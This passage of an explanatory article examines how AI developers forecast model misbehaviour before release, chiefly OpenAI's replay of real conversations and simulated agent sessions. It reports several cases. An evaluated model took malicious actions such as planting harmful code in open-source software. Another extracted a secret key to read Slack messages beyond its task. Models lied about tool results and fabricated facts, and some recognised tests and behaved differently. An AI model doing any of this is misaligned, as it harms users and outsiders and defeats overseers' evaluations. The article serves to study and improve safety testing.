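Britain's AI Security Institute had the opposite difficulty, because it found misbehaviour that might not occur in real use. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outsiders, such as trying to get harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes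 spotted genuine mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nobody can get hurt, these results are much weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. However, in real incidents, models from other companies have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking forbidden actions.

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the same institute, considers how AI systems may become harder to audit before release. It draws on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government, non-profits and universities. Its findings are informed opinion about the future, but the figures from Apollo and the institute's own tests show that the problem already affects how evaluators can interpret a good score.

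### Replaying real conversations with the new model

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. It has six steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user.
2. Discard the current model's reply to that message.
3. Have the candidate model, the one the company may release, write a new reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and add any to the list.
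5. Fix a way of measuring each fault, and use it to estimate how common the fault will be.
6. After release, apply the same measure to real replies and compare.

Replayed prompts come from real users, so they contain few of the cues that would let a model recognize a test. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. The company also doesn't have to guess what people will ask, at least for existing uses.

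The grader is another AI model with written instructions. If it flags *K* of *N* replies, the forecast is roughly *K*/*N*. Williams and colleagues used (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), so that a fault never flagged in 100,000 replies gets a forecast of 0.5 per 100,000 instead of zero.

They tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026, which covered three transitions from one model to the next. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of them disallowed or sensitive content such as hate and self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. Sycophancy isn't on the list, although encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions come close.

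The sample left out business customers, programming agents, conversations with attached files, and anyone who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore apply best to ordinary text conversations.

The researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests for GPT-5.4 in advance. They then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts in April, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The analyses of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

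### What the simulation predicted well

A manager deciding whether to release a model probably wants to know first whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with the challenging prompts in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of content at each of the three transitions.

| Change in real use | Cases | Simulation got the direction right | Challenging prompts got it right |
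|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Simulation did much better on the large changes, but neither method did much better than chance on the small ones. Three of the six large changes that the challenging prompts missed concerned extremism, where every model had passed every prompt. Without those three, simulation predicted 9 of the remaining 10 correctly and the challenging prompts predicted 7, which isn't a convincing difference. The three misses are still a weakness of the prompts, because a test that every model passes can't predict a rise. Only four of the 13 large changes came from the GPT-5.4 forecast, so the result needs repeating on later releases.

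The predicted rates were also roughly accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might get a forecast of 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences.

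The simulation's strong correlation with the outcome is weak evidence that it forecasts well. Some faults are about 100 times as common as others and stay that way from model to model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

When the researchers ran the search for unknown faults on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about this fault before launch. This was the only important new misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT across these releases, so the search had only one known case to find. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, and a rarer or subtler fault would have been harder to find.

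### What it got wrong

Repeating the previous model's rates costs almost nothing, and the simulation failed to beat that forecast overall. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast *p* by how improbable it made the count that later occurred:

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

For GPT-5.4, simulation had a lower (better) score in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly worse score on average. The *p*-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two thirds of the time.

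The *p*-value had been 0.20 with the forecasts registered in April. The researchers then noticed that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. They reported the correction although it weakened the evidence for their own method. They also corrected an error in the comparison with challenging prompts, where simulation still did better (*p* = 0.047). They had seen the outcomes by then, so they don't treat that result as confirmation.

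Simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold. This is weaker support for simulation than it seems, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on categories selected for having changed. Simulation lost in 6 of the 9 categories that stayed about the same, and before a release nobody knows which categories will change.

Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from excellent to badly misleading. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

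| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful, because it predicted a threefold rise that the no-change forecast missed. Relying on the forecast for calculator hacking would have done harm, because it predicted that the fault would almost disappear, when it tripled. The simulation underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21, although it had detected the same fault in GPT-5.1.

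To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. That difference was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by about 2.5-fold. The researchers mostly suspect the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which OpenAI has since changed. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably better.

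A more basic limitation is that the old model wrote the earlier part of each conversation. A candidate model that slowly draws people into depending on it would be tested on conversations with users who had been talking to its predecessor. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments were preliminary. This limitation probably matters more for emotional reliance or flattery than for a lie about a search.

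### Simulating an agent's surroundings

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and sends messages. A company can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the model might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another AI model simulate the results of the agent's actions. This simulator has access to a record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past results, and read-only versions of online services.

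Williams and colleagues tested these aids by showing a judge, also an AI model, pairs of real and simulated sessions. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

OpenAI took the same approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It used both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to replay 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be chance. In one of the flagged Astra sessions, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

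But the simulation was less convincing this time. The judge mistook simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but it would not account for any tasks where Astra recognized the test without writing that down.

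### Faults too rare to appear

However realistic the simulation is, it can only find faults that occur in the sample. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

If a fault occurs in 0.003% of replies, a sample of 100,000 replies will contain 3 faulty ones on average (*Np* = 3). The company then has a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, since 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.95.

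| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 95% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 30 million |

A single sighting usually isn't enough, because graders make mistakes, and when a fault is this rare, most of the cases they flag may be false alarms. Williams and colleagues based their claim that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misalignment on the assumption that their search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. A fault is nearly certain to appear that often only if about 20 appearances are expected, so their 700,000 conversations could rule out new faults only down to a rate of about 0.003%. The first row of the table reaches the same rate with a seventh as many conversations.

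These limits matter because so many people use the products. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion replies a day. A fault that occurs once in 10 million replies would then happen about 100 times a day, but a simulation with a million replies would have only about a 10% chance of producing it at all. This would matter little if the fault were an awkward phrase, but even one reply that gives practical help with a biological weapon may be too many.

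Serious failures also occur because people who want dangerous help look for ways to get it and repeat whatever works. Because random sampling misses this behavior, the past rate of dangerous replies is a poor guide to the future rate, and red-teaming is a better way to look for them. OpenAI presents simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing.

A company can find some rare faults with fewer replies by replaying only the conversations where it expects them. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million replies overall, always in the 1% of conversations that concern a risky subject. The company would need 300,000 replies from those conversations to find it, instead of 30 million from all conversations. It would then divide the measured rate by 100 to get the rate for all conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions. It fails if the fault also occurs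 where nobody expected it, and no sample of old conversations can include uses that only the new model makes possible.

### A version for outsiders

University researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, could be used instead. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when people got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of them with five OpenAI models and compared the results with OpenAI's private records across 19 categories of fault.

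The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of about eleven. This is crude but enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one. In the main paper, which covered three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Forecasts using WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one, although the old conversations contained none.

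Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools or about finishing a task, than for the other categories. The average error for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was only 3.6-fold, so a few very large misses probably account for most of the 37-fold difference. The forecasts for these six were very likely worse because WildChat consists mostly of short chats from before people used these products as agents. In about two thirds of the sample, the user had sent no more than two messages.

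Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test, which concentrates on high-stakes situations. The two rankings agreed on the order of the models in 53 of the 55 pairs. The agreement is surprising because most WildChat prompts are ordinary requests, and 3% of the conversations are only a greeting.

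Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the rankings, but don't know which is right. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high, in which case outsiders could learn something about dangerous behaviour from cheap, ordinary data. Or common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, may largely determine Petri's overall score. The agreement would then show only that both methods measure general quality, and neither ranking would be good evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour.

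Release dates might also explain some of the agreement. Newer models tend to score higher on both tests, and any two tests with that trend would produce similar rankings. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would help show how much of the agreement comes from release dates. Another limitation is that an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's own products. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers used o3 as the judge, but OpenAI made o3 too.

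### What a team needs to carry an alignment test into a product

OpenAI's method has become a regular part of its releases. The GPT-5.6 system card has separate sections on simulated ChatGPT traffic and simulated internal use, and the GPT-6 Astra card reports the Codex simulation. OpenAI says the results have informed its release decisions, but it doesn't name one that they changed.

Other teams could copy much of this. The earlier example was a test of how often a chatbot endorses a user's mistaken medical belief. To use that test in a release process, a team would need at least the following.

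| Requirement | In the medical example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Representative inputs | A random sample of recent conversations | Evidence, nearly all from OpenAI |
| A fixed measure | The same grader and instructions before and after release | Mostly judgement |
| A threshold tied to a decision | Hold the release if the rate is at least 1.5 times the current model's | Judgement |
| An owner | One person who runs the test and can delay the launch | Judgement, supported by case studies |
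| A check after release | The same count on real replies two weeks later | Evidence that it exposes bad forecasts |

The evidence is strongest for using representative inputs. Simulation predicted large changes better than the challenging prompts did, and recent conversations gave better forecasts than old public ones. These results all come from a company testing its own method on its own products, and they cover only faults common enough to be counted.

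Unless the measure stays fixed, a change in the score could come from the grader instead of the model. This is more a point of logic than an experimental finding, but OpenAI's copying mistake shows how easily one wrong number can change a conclusion. If the team has to improve its grader, it should also run the new version on the old model's replies.

The threshold is the hardest part to get right, and none of these studies compared releases with and without one. The threshold also has to suit the sample size. Suppose the current model endorses mistaken beliefs in 10 replies per 100,000 and the candidate does so in 15. If the team replays 100,000 conversations with each, it should expect about 10 and 15 bad replies, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. With a million conversations each, the counts would be about 100 and 150, and chance alone would almost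 never produce a gap that large.

More data won't remove the simulation's errors, which are typically 1.5-fold, as large as the rise the team wants to detect. The team should run the replay on both models, as OpenAI did with Astra and Sol, instead of comparing a simulated rate with a real one. Flaws that affect both models equally would then cancel out, but those that affect only one would remain, so a person should read the flagged replies when the result is close to the threshold.

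No study has isolated the effect of making someone responsible for this work. The argument for doing so comes from cases where nobody was responsible, such as sycophancy at OpenAI before April 2025 and the benchmarks that their developers stopped updating.

The check after release has better support. Without it, nobody would have learned that the forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, or that the simulated environment caused the error. But one check may not be enough. Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of many faults varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of that variation. The team could repeat the count every few weeks and publish it beside the original forecast, as Williams and colleagues suggest companies do in system cards. Customers could then judge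 how far to trust the company's next forecast.
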